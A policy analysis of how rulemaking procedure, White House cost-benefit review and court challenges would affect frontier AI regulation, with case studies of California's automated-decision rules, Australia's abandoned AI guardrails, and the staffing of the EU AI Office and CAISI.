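In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that federal rulemaking had "ossified", a term he credited to Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency. Since the mid-1970s, presidents and Congress had required more analysis, and courts had demanded longer explanations. McGarity blamed the courts most, because an agency that expected a lawsuit had to assemble an enormous record before publishing anything. He thought agencies therefore regulated too little, took too long, abandoned proposals, and resorted to improper substitutes for rules. Richard Pierce, another law professor,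 later wrote that officials will rarely start a rule that will take five to ten years and has an even chance of losing in court.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) checked these claims against the 2,792 rules that the Department of the Interior proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990. It compared the years before and after procedural requirements supposedly stalled rulemaking.

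| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final rules issued within 200 days of the proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final rules issued within one year of the proposal | About 90% | About 65% |

The department had become slower, but it also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period and finished about 90% of them within two years. Only 17 rules in the dataset took five years or more.

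Some of the extra time went into explaining the rules. The average final rule from the department's National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. In a typical 1959 rule, officials wrote only that they had considered "all relevant matters presented", without naming them.

The comparison has two large gaps, which Yackee and Yackee acknowledge. They start timing when the department publishes a proposal, so they miss the earlier work on the analysis and OIRA's first review. They also cannot count the rules that officials never proposed because they expected trouble.

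Most of Interior's rules were also much less controversial than a frontier AI rule would be. The closest comparison in the data is probably the rules on endangered species. From 1974 to 1990, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished fewer than 60% of these within a year of proposing them, compared with virtually all of its other rules. Like the endangered species rules, a rule on dangerous AI capabilities would depend on complicated scientific evidence and could provoke strong political opposition.

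Other research also finds that rulemaking is slow but does not stop. *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) looked at all federal agencies since 1983 and found no sign that procedure systematically hampers them. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and found that state agencies issue many rules. That is encouraging for New York if it uses its power to write frontier AI rules. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took.

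Pierce disagrees in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, arguing that the natural standard for whether a rulemaking took too long is the deadline Congress set, and that agencies rarely meet those deadlines. He also maintains that every study of economically significant rules has found strong evidence of ossification.

Both sides can be right, because Yackee and Yackee measured ordinary rules and Pierce describes the largest. A binding test requirement for frontier models would be a large rule, so procedure would probably delay it considerably, but the evidence gives little reason to think procedure alone would prevent it.

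### OIRA's workload

Some of the delay comes from a shortage of staff at OIRA. *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) compares how politics and OIRA's resources affected the review of more than 22,000 rules. Politics affected the length of a review, but reviews also took longer when OIRA had too few people for its workload. The shortage also limited the president's ability to speed up priority rules. Understaffing at OIRA might therefore delay an AI rule even if the White House wanted it quickly.

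OIRA's staff fell from 90 when it began to 45 by 2013, according to Roll Call's *More Resources for Regulatory Review Would Benefit Consumers* (2013), while federal regulatory agencies added about 75,000 employees. Since 2025 OIRA has also had to review the rules of independent agencies. Completed reviews have not yet risen as a result; they fell from 554 in 2024 to 450 in 2025.

### Faster routes to a rule

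The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip public comment for "good cause", which means that inviting comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO found that agencies cited good cause for 41 of the 55 rules they issued quickly in response to COVID-19. An agency might well have good cause for a rule responding to a newly released model that was helping people attack hospitals. It probably would not for a rule based on a general worry about future models, especially if it had known about the danger for months.

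An agency can also issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency asks for comments. It normally still needs good cause to do this. Agencies requested comments on 99% of the interim final rules that GAO studied, but by the time people comment, developers have already paid to comply and the agency has less reason to change its mind. The economic analysis can also be weaker, since agencies reported economic effects for only 66% of the rules in GAO's study.

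Congress can set a deadline for a rule. Some courts have accepted a deadline that left no time for public comment as good cause for skipping it, and the FRONTIER Act's 180 days might be short enough to qualify. A deadline also lets outsiders sue an agency that misses it. But it doesn't give the agency more economists, so the rule will probably be late or its analysis thin.

On any of these routes, a court could reject the agency's reason for skipping public comment and strike down the rule. The agency would then have to start again and take public comment.

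Repealing a rule can be faster than making one. In October 2025 OIRA told agencies that slow rulemaking imposes significant costs, but it shortened its review only for deregulation. Review now usually takes at most 28 days for a repeal that depends on facts, and at most 14 days for a repeal of a rule the agency considers plainly unlawful. For the second kind, OIRA also encourages agencies to skip public comment. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) objects that OIRA would have practically no time to consider the legal, policy or economic consequences.

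A later administration could therefore remove a frontier AI rule in much less time than it took to adopt. An impact analysis that counts ten years of the rule's benefits may overstate them.

### When is delay worth it?

Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall found that rules with longer OIRA reviews had more thorough analysis, according to Roll Call. Review may improve the analysis, or OIRA may just spend longer on complicated rules, which need more analysis anyway. Experts whom GAO interviewed about tax rules also disagreed about whether review helps. Some pointed out that the rules OIRA had reviewed came with longer explanations, while others saw more delay and no better rules.

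A rough calculation shows how much improvement would be enough. Suppose a reporting rule brings benefits of $325 million a year and costs $150 million, for a net benefit of $175 million. Five months of OIRA review then gives up about $73 million. If the rule lasts ten years, the review pays for itself by raising the net benefit by about $7 million a year, or 4%. A good reviewer could plausibly achieve that by removing one useless requirement. If the rule lasts only two years before new technology or a new president makes it obsolete, the improvement has to be 21%. **The shorter a rule's likely life, the less review it can afford.**

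Waiting can also keep a government from imposing a rule that will soon be obsolete. The Commerce Department rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it, when companies had already begun preparing to comply. But it did so because a new president had taken office, and a longer review would have helped only by letting him stop the rule sooner. When the technology might change, an agency can keep the rule's basic duty and revise the list of tests more often.

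### What courts look for

A challenger can rely on the statute behind the rule or on the Administrative Procedure Act. Under the Act's "arbitrary or capricious" standard, judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors, looked at the evidence and gave reasons that make sense, not whether they would have chosen the same rule. The impact analysis is part of the record they read.

*Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) is the best-known example. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had required companies to include board candidates nominated by some shareholders in the voting materials they send to all shareholders. A federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down eleven months after the commission adopted it. The commission had a statutory duty to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation, and the court decided that the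 commission had not properly assessed the rule's economic consequences. The judges found that it had treated costs and benefits inconsistently, left some costs unquantified without explaining why, and failed to answer serious objections.

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the statute let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants if doing so was "appropriate and necessary". The agency refused to consider cost when it decided to regulate. It later estimated that compliance would cost $9.6 billion a year, and it could put a dollar value on only $4 million to $6 million of the direct benefits. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency five to four, reasoning that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good.

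The same decision is also some help to a regulator that cannot quantify a catastrophe, because the Court expressly declined to require a formal analysis that puts a dollar value on every advantage and disadvantage. The agency lost because it ignored cost, and it might have won if it had considered cost and explained why the health benefits were worth it.

A rule can stay in force even after the agency loses in court. Judges can cancel the rule, suspend it while the case continues, or send it back to the agency and leave it in force. The mercury rule was more than three years old when the Supreme Court ruled, and many power plants had already installed the equipment. A lower court left the rule in place while the agency corrected its reasoning. A study described in The Regulatory Review found that court rulings sending rules back to agencies did not significantly impede the agencies' goals.

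### What did *Loper Bright* change?

For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If Congress told the Commerce Department to ensure the "security" of AI models, the department could no longer count on a court to accept its reading that "security" covers tests for bioweapons knowledge.

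After the ruling, courts still judge an agency's factual findings, predictions and policy choices under the "arbitrary or capricious" standard. Congress can also still give an agency discretion by statute. A law that clearly gave an agency the power to set testing standards for frontier models would leave much of the detail to the agency.

Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?*, go further, arguing that *Loper Bright* makes cost-benefit analysis necessary unless a statute forbids it. They note that the Court cited *Michigan* once when discussing flexible words such as "appropriate" and once when discussing reasoned decisions. Two citations in a case about who interprets statutes are weak support for such a broad claim. Graham and Noe also acknowledge that they are former OIRA officials who helped develop the practices they defend.

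Their prediction about where the courts are heading has better support. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution plan because the agency had not adequately answered an objection raised in the comments. In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled against a share-buyback disclosure rule within six months of the rule's adoption, and required that its benefits be rationally related to its costs. In 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down a Federal Trade Commission rule that had greatly expanded what companies must report before a merger. The court found that the commission had not adequately shown that the benefits were reasonably related to the costs, and had not considered less burdensome alternatives.

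The buyback and merger cases should worry anyone drafting an AI reporting rule. Both involved duties to supply information, which are supposed to be easy to justify, yet both agencies struggled to show what the information was worth. Federal courts covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which have been especially strict, decided both cases. A trade association with members in those states could choose to sue there.

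### A record that could survive

A frontier AI rule would need clear authority in a statute's text. GAO reports that after *Loper Bright*, the chief lawyer of the Internal Revenue Service told staff to base tax rules on specific powers granted by Congress and to avoid relying on ambiguity alone. The same advice applies to AI rules, particularly because opponents would probably also invoke the major questions doctrine.

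The agency would have to show how it calculated the costs. Commerce's 2024 reporting proposal would have been vulnerable on this point because it did not explain its estimate of 5,000 hours. In a final rule, Commerce would have had to answer the trade associations' objections with evidence or a better estimate.

Unquantified benefits need more explanation than quantified ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission lost the buyback case partly because it said the effects were impossible to quantify but had not properly considered the methods critics had suggested. An AI regulator should explain what data are missing, respond to each serious suggestion for filling the gap, and describe step by step how the rule would prevent harm. If the rule requires incident reports, the regulator should show who would read them, what those readers could do about a dangerous model, and why developers would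 not share the same information voluntarily. Test results and past incidents would help, even if none of the incidents was catastrophic.

A break-even table would also help if it covered several levels of severity and the agency explained why the required reduction in risk is plausible. The agency should also compare the rule with a cheaper version, such as one requiring annual instead of quarterly reports, and explain what benefit the extra cost brings.

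Secrecy would make all of this harder, because a court reviews the reasons and evidence the agency had when it acted, and the public needs enough of that evidence to comment on it. If the strongest evidence comes from classified tests or companies' confidential records, the agency may have to publish a summary and let judges see the rest privately. Judges may defer more to the government on national security than on share buybacks, but an agency cannot count on that.

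Congress could avoid much of this risk by writing the main duties into the statute. Courts apply the "arbitrary or capricious" standard to agencies, not legislatures. Under that standard, a company could challenge how Commerce carried out a testing requirement but not Congress's decision to require tests.

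## Does review change what a rule says?

OIRA review rarely stops a federal rule and tends to change details more than substance. No frontier AI rule has completed this review, so the best evidence on AI comes from California, where a state agency proposed rules on automated decisions, published an estimate that they would cost $3.5 billion in the first year, and then cut them back sharply. The estimate probably caused some of the cuts, but fear of lawsuits and doubts about the agency's authority over AI better explain the most important ones.

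### What happens to federal rules in review

Agencies withdraw about 6% of the rules they send to OIRA, and OIRA formally returns fewer than 1%, according to Dudley. A withdrawal may not be final, because the agency can revise the rule and resubmit it. Agency and OIRA staff settle most disagreements between themselves.

In 2024 interviews about whether cost-benefit review could stop a frontier AI rule, administrative lawyers and a former OIRA adviser gave reasons to think it usually would not. One lawyer who had worked in two federal departments found that the analysis was essentially always an afterthought. Officials often write it after choosing the rule, so it cannot have guided their choice. Many analyses are only a few pages of general discussion, which gives OIRA little basis for arguing for a higher threshold or a longer deadline. OIRA also cannot delay a rule for long if the president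 wants it.

The interviews suggested that OIRA changes narrow technical rules more than broad ones. For example, an economist can dispute both numbers in a rule that makes companies answer questions within 30 days if they train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but a rule that tells developers to manage severe risks responsibly has no numbers to dispute. Broad wording might protect a frontier AI rule in review, though it would also make the rule harder to enforce. This evidence is thin, since most of these judgements come from talking to or reading two to four people, and some from only one.

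Several of the assumptions behind them are out of date. In 2024 the administration favoured regulation, a rule needed full impact analysis only if its annual effect was at least $200 million, and independent agencies were outside OIRA's review. None of that is true now, and agencies also face the ten-for-one repeal requirement. An agency would now find it much harder to issue a strict AI rule against the White House's wishes.

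Published research mostly finds that economic analysis has modest effects on rules. The economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock surveyed the evidence in 2008 and concluded that it had had little impact on regulatory decisions. Jerry Ellig, Patrick McLaughlin and John Morrall later scored the analyses behind major rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2010, and found that their quality was generally low under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama. They summarized earlier research as showing that analysis rarely if ever dictates a decision, occasionally affects an important part of it, and more often has smaller effects.

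They also found that agencies produced weaker analysis when their outlook matched the president's. Conservative agencies produced better analysis under Obama, and liberal ones under Bush. A likely explanation is that an agency with the president's support does not need a good analysis to get its rule approved. If so, review is least demanding for the rules the White House most wants, which are also the ones most likely to take effect.

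The text of a rule can still change in review for reasons that have little to do with economics. In a 2015 study of more than 1,500 rules, Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee found that rules were more likely to change when interest groups lobbied during the review. Change was also more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Lobbyists may choose rules that are already likely to change, though the study tried to correct for this statistically. Lobbying of this kind is easy to imagine for frontier AI, where a few wealthy companies would pay the costs of a rule and the benefits would be spread over everyone.

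Like the studies of delay, this research misses any rules that officials weakened or dropped beforehand because they expected trouble.

### California's first draft

In November 2020, California voters approved a ballot measure that created the California Privacy Protection Agency and required it to write rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. The agency asked for early comments in February 2023 and held three public sessions in May 2024, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT), and Insurance*. The agency completed its economic assessment in August 2024.

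A letter from the California Department of Finance (2024) followed in September. The department generally agreed with the method but found some of the results hard to believe. The assessment described a $6 billion rise in tax revenue as 0.3% of the total, when it would be 2% to 3%. It also projected that investment across the state would rise by almost 36% by 2036, including in industries the rules did not affect. The department asked for better explanations of these figures but did not ask the agency to weaken the rules.

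Genest and Williams (2024), consultants hired by the California Chamber of Commerce, argued in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* that the agency had understated the costs and greatly overstated the benefits. They pointed out that the wage figures left out health insurance, pensions and payroll taxes, which add 30% or more. The assessment had also left out companies based in other states and the ongoing cost of having people make decisions for customers who refuse automated ones.

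Their larger claim, that the rules could cost California tens of billions of dollars a year by discouraging the use of AI, is much weaker. It starts from a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise global output by 7%, which would be worth about $400 billion a year to California. They gave no evidence of how much of this gain the rules would prevent.

Their criticism of the benefit estimate was better. Almost all the benefits that the agency had put in dollars came from preventing cybercrime, so the result depended on how fast cybercrime would grow without the rules. The figures that Genest and Williams reproduce imply that losses from one kind of email fraud rose to about 4.6 times their original level between 2016 and 2023, which is growth of 24% a year. The agency had divided the total percentage increase by the number of years, which gave 45%, and then compounded it. At that rate, losses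 would have grown to 13 times their original level over the same period.

With the growth rates corrected, the consultants estimated that reported cybercrime would cost California businesses $9.2 billion in 2036, compared with $105.2 billion in the agency's assessment. But the rules might still have been worth their cost. The agency assumed that true losses were five times reported ones and that its rules would prevent 12.6% of them. On those assumptions, the corrected benefit in 2036 would be about $5.8 billion, well above the rules' average yearly cost of about $1.1 billion. The agency had taken the fivefold adjustment from a study of ransomware alone. Without it, the benefit would be about $1.2 billion, roughly equal to the cost.

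The weakest part is the 12.6% figure, which came from an IBM report comparing companies by their shortage of security staff, the complexity of their systems and their compliance with existing regulations. According to Genest and Williams, one study in the agency's bibliography found no evidence that strong auditing led to fewer successful attacks.

The agency had already received all this criticism when it opened the formal rulemaking on November 22, 2024, but it went ahead with the broad version. State law gave it a year to finish the rulemaking or start again.

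### What the agency removed

The board discussed narrowing the rules on April 4, 2025, and approved a revised draft for public comment on May 1. Jennifer Urban, the board's chair, described the automated-decision rules as "cut to the bone", National Law Review's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reported. The main changes were:

| Subject | November 2024 draft | Revised rules |
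|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Named and defined separately | All references removed |
| Automated decisions | Included tools that substantially help a person decide | Only tools that replace or substantially replace the person |
| Types of decision | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Finance, housing, education, work and health care |
| Profiling for advertising, at work, in education or in public places | Covered by the automated-decision rules | Removed from those rules; some risk assessments remain |
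| Training AI | Risk assessments, and a right to opt out for certain uses | No separate opt-out; risk assessments only for certain intended uses |
| Errors and discrimination | Some businesses had to evaluate their tools and adopt safeguards | Specific evaluation and policy duties removed |
| Uses whose privacy risks outweigh their benefits | Prohibited | Avoiding them is the stated goal of a risk assessment |
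| Information sent to the agency | A shortened version of each risk assessment | Yearly totals and a statement certified under penalty of perjury; full reports on request |
| Cybersecurity audits | No phase-in by size; company boards involved | Phased in by company size; executives responsible instead |

The change most relevant to frontier AI was in the rules on training. The earlier draft would have required a risk assessment for some uses of personal data to train AI that could create deepfakes or run generative models, such as large language models. The revised version dropped both triggers but did not exempt AI companies. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the rules may still apply to personal information that an AI system processes, whether or not the rules mention AI.

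The remaining rules still included the basic duties of notice, explanation and opt-out for important decisions made by automated tools. A business can refuse the opt-out in some cases, for example if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to change the decision.

The second round of comments changed very little. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) notes that the agency kept the May version. The board adopted it on July 24, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved it on September 22.

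The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but many duties start later. The automated-decision duties start on January 1, 2027, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity*. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess uses of data that began before 2026. The first audit reports are due in April 2028 for the largest businesses, 2029 for medium-sized ones and 2030 for the rest.

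### Where the 64% saving came from

The agency estimated that its changes would save businesses $2.25 billion in the first year, or 64% of the original $3.5 billion cost. Only about $0.7 billion of that saving came from narrowing the automated-decision rules. Most of the rest came from the cybersecurity audits, partly because the agency postponed many of them.

Automated decisions had the largest percentage saving, 83%, all of it from a change in one guess. Averaged over three scenarios, the original assessment in effect assumed that the duties applied to 58% of businesses. The revised estimate assumed 10%, which is 83% lower. Some reduction was clearly justified, because the agency had removed behavioural advertising, which many businesses use, from the rules. But it based the 10% on its own "knowledge and expertise", so nobody can tell how close the true saving was to 83%.

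Part of the audit saving came from a new assumption about companies rather than a change to the rules. The first assessment assumed that between 10% and 50% of companies, depending on their size, already followed a recognised security framework and would need 30% fewer hours for an audit. The agency later decided that existing law already required all of them to have one, so it applied the 30% reduction to everyone. This may be the correct legal baseline. But if companies already have good security, an audit rule should also prevent fewer crimes, and the agency did not reduce its estimate of the benefits to match.

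The estimated benefits instead rose from $186 billion to $282 billion over ten years, according to the CPPA statement, even though the rules now required less and started later. The new ten-year period ended in 2037 instead of 2036, and the benefit in the final year rose from $66 billion to $111 billion. That increase is almost exactly one more year of growth at the 66% rate that the first assessment used for corporate data breaches. Genest and Williams had calculated that the correct rate was 30%. The agency therefore seems to have kept the disputed rate, which made delaying the rules look like an improvement.

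The estimate of lost jobs is also hard to reconcile with the revision. First-year direct costs fell by 64%, but predicted job losses fell by only 6%, from 98,000 to 92,000.

An impact analysis should help an agency choose between versions of a rule, but the final comparison could not do this. CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* lists these totals over ten years:

| Version | Benefits | Costs |
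|---|---|---|
| Adopted rules | $282 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Less strict alternative | $60.1 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Stricter alternative | $186 billion | $19.6 billion |

The adopted rules appear cheaper than the less strict alternative and more beneficial than the stricter one, which is not believable. The agency had revised its figures for the adopted rules but apparently not for the alternatives, so the table compares estimates based on different assumptions.

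### Why did the board narrow the rules?

The order of events is the best evidence that the cost estimate was not enough on its own to change the rule. The board had the $3.5 billion figure in 2024 and still proposed the broad version. It changed course in April 2025, after receiving hundreds of comments, many of which warned of lawsuits.

According to the transcript of the April 4 meeting (CPPA, 2025), Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had helped write the 2020 ballot measure, began with six legal challenges that he expected from industry. Critics said, for example, that the agency had exceeded its authority by regulating behavioural advertising, and that making companies write risk assessments was compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Mactaggart also objected to regulating AI "through the back door of privacy" and warned that the rules would help people who wanted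 Congress to override California's privacy law. He turned to the $3.5 billion, the lost jobs and the lost investment only after making these arguments.

Another member, Jeffrey Worthe, doubted that voters in 2020 had meant to regulate AI, since most knew little about it. He suggested removing the automated-decision rules. Urban replied that the statute required the agency to write rules on the subject, so removing them would create a new legal risk. Legal limits therefore discouraged the board from either covering AI broadly or dropping the rules.

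*CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025) also connects the removal of AI to criticism that the agency was exceeding its authority. The agency rejected that criticism, and at the May meeting its lawyers repeatedly told the board that it could lawfully keep stricter rules, even if they cost more. The board seems to have been avoiding a dispute that its lawyers thought it could win.

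The First Amendment threat was credible because in August 2024 a federal appeals court had blocked a California law that made companies write reports on how their online services might harm children. Two of the later changes addressed this kind of challenge. The agency no longer required companies to submit a shortened version of every assessment, and it turned the ban on uses with excessive risks into a goal. Neither change would have saved much money in the agency's estimate.

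Cost had a clearer influence on the cybersecurity audits. At the May meeting, recorded in CPPA's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025), a staff lawyer said the phase-in responded to the board's request for ways to "significantly reduce the cost". She also warned that consumers' data would be at risk for longer. The statute requires annual audits, so the board could delay and simplify them but not abolish them. Focusing on the first-year cost made delay especially attractive, because moving an audit from 2028 to 2030 removes its whole cost from the first year even if the company eventually pays the same amount.

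The board also wanted more analysis on this point. IAPP's *CPPA Board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT, cybersecurity audit* reports that Drew Liebert, another member, asked what would happen if companies with over $1 billion in revenue had a different deadline.

For the automated-decision rules, cost and legal risk are harder to separate. Narrowing the definition reduced the estimated cost and also brought the rules closer to European and Colorado law, which industry groups had requested. In its statement, the CPPA usually explains these cuts as a way to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time", which could refer to cost, politics or both.

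Political pressure probably mattered, but how much is unclear from the record. A group of state legislators wrote to the agency in February 2025, arguing that it was exceeding its authority. Governor Gavin Newsom, who appoints the chair and one other member of the five-person board, also wrote a letter, saying he was pleased with the April 4 decision. His letter came too late to influence that decision, but it may have discouraged the board from restoring anything in May.

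The original assessment put benefits at $186 billion and costs at $9.7 billion over ten years, so the full comparison gave the board no reason to narrow the rules. But the debate focused on the cost estimate and largely left out the benefits. The board may have been right to distrust the benefit estimate, but the cost figures were doubtful too. The model's results for the effect on the state's economy ranged from minus $30 billion to plus $280 billion in different years, with losses at first and gains later. One member mistook these figures for the lower and upper limits of a single forecast and complained that the range was too wide to mean anything.

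The automated-decision rules were in an especially weak position in that debate because they had a first-year cost of $835 million and no quantified benefit. All the benefits with a dollar value came from the audits and risk assessments. The automated-decision rules then had the largest percentage cut. Critics of cost-benefit review would expect this, but the legal objections to those rules could also explain it.

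The cost estimate probably determined much of the audit timetable and made it easier to narrow the definition of automated decisions, but it had little to do with removing explicit references to AI. A frontier AI rule under a clear statute would avoid many of the legal objections that the California agency faced. It would also cover perhaps a dozen companies instead of thousands, so opponents would have a much smaller paperwork cost to quote. They would be more likely to cite estimates of lost innovation, like the tens of billions of dollars a year that the Chamber's consultants suggested.

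### Australia's mandatory guardrails

Australia abandoned its plan for mandatory AI rules in 2025, after economic advice that came much earlier in the process. In September 2024 the government had proposed ten "guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The guardrails would also have applied to general-purpose models, so they might have covered frontier developers.

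In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the plan until the government had checked whether existing laws on consumer protection, privacy and other subjects already dealt with the risks. In its view, new rules specific to AI should be a last resort. That December the government published a National AI Plan that relied mainly on existing laws and dropped the mandatory guardrails. It also announced an A$29.9 million AI Safety Institute to study the technology and advise regulators.

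The government's decision closely followed the commission's advice, but other things had changed too. After the May 2025 election, Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed the guardrails, lost his post to Tim Ayres. The government had also made productivity a priority for its new term. It may have asked for and welcomed advice that supported a decision it already wanted to make.

The commission's best-known figure, an estimate that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over ten years, did not measure the effect of the guardrails either. If the guardrails had prevented 1% of that gain, they would have cost A$1.2 billion; at 10%, they would have cost A$11.6 billion. A government would need to know which was closer to the truth, and how much harm the guardrails would prevent, before it could say they failed a cost-benefit test.

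Timing may explain why Australia dropped its plan while California only narrowed its rules. California's agency had a statutory duty to write rules and a detailed draft that it could trim. Australia had a proposal but no bill, so ministers could drop it without repealing anything or missing a legal deadline. Economic advice may therefore have more influence before a legislature commits to a rule than once an agency is writing one, but the two cases differ in so many other ways that they can only suggest this.

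## How much staff and money do AI regulators have, and how much do they need?

The European Union had about 36 people in the unit that oversees the most capable models when its power to fine frontier developers took effect on August 2, 2026. CAISI, which tests such models for the US federal government, had a $10 million appropriation for the year. Campaigners want the EU to have 160 people on this work by 2030, and a Washington think tank estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything asked of it. Those numbers make sense for a body that tests every important model itself, but one that mainly checks companies' documents could manage with far fewer people.

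### Who can give orders, and who can only test

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how they escalate. The office can demand documents about a model. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to withdraw the model from the EU market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

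CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute test models only by agreement with the developers, and neither can stop a release if a model does badly. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require export licences and punish companies that export without them. Its budget was $191 million in fiscal 2025, about 19 times CAISI's, but the bureau covers everything from computer chips to machine tools, so its budget is a poor guide to how many of its staff understand AI models.

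Attorneys general enforce the California and New York laws by suing companies, and Illinois appears to have chosen the same approach. New York is also setting up an AI office in its Department of Financial Services. The attorneys general have large legal staffs, but those lawyers also handle consumer fraud, pollution and many other matters, and few of them could judge whether a safety test was sound.

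| Body | Staff or money | Can it give developers orders? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 145 staff, 36 of them in the unit for the most capable models (August 2026) | Yes |
| CAISI | $10 million appropriation (fiscal 2026) | No, it only tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million to start with (2023); over 150 staff (December 2024) | No, it only tests |
| US export-control bureau | $191 million for all its work (fiscal 2025) | Yes, on exports |
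| State attorneys general | No separate budget for frontier AI | Only through the courts |

### The EU's 36 people

Counts of the European unit's staff range from 36 to over 40. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 on July 28, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, gave 37 a few days later. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a Commission official's figure of about 145 for the whole AI Office. On any of these counts, about three-quarters of the office's staff work outside the unit.

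Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff at the office in December 2024, of whom only about 30 were implementing the AI Act. The office has therefore grown by about 70% since then. The part that enforces the frontier duties seems to have grown much less, though Voss may have counted a slightly different group.

Fortune (2026) reported on July 31 that the EU's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan to hire 53. But under the Digital Omnibus, the office now also supervises AI products whose maker developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Some of the new staff will presumably do that work instead of checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

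### Where does 160 come from?

In an open letter, eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to increase its enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The number seems to come from a report by Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for strong enforcement. As Christoph describes it, the report found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models.

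The number is easy to misread because people used it in 2025 for the whole AI Office. That year, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* warned that even 160 staff in total might be too few, and reported that Voss wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone.

In July 2026, researchers and campaign groups sent the Commission's president an appeal, apparently the same letter, that was mostly about using the new powers early. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes its argument that the regime's credibility depends on the Commission being willing to impose penalties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. If she is right, a 2030 staffing target comes too late for the most important period.

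The best argument for a larger staff is in another open letter, from November 2026, by The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French group CeSIA. According to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the letter argues that the most demanding EU duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs people who can verify claims about computing power and test results. An expert might need a few days to read a developer's report on a biological weapons test, and a team could need weeks to repeat the test.

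If the frontier duties apply to a dozen developers, the unit has three people per developer with its staff of 36, including managers and lawyers. With a staff of 160, it would have about 13.

The AI Office's frontier unit would have to add 124 people to grow from 36 to 160, which would be hard. The whole office grew by about 60 people in the 20 months from December 2024, or three a month. If the frontier unit alone hired at that rate and nobody left, it would reach 160 in early 2030.

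### CAISI's budget

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also had $10 million from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress, the think tank which made the $84 million estimate, therefore puts CAISI's actual budget at about $15 million.

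The Trump administration's fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June briefing from the standards agency that houses CAISI. The Institute for Progress puts the request at $27 million. At the same time, the administration wants to cut NIST's laboratory funding from $844 million to $729 million.

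As of that June briefing, the House's draft budget gave the laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the administration wanted. That total covers many programmes, so it does not guarantee CAISI any particular amount.

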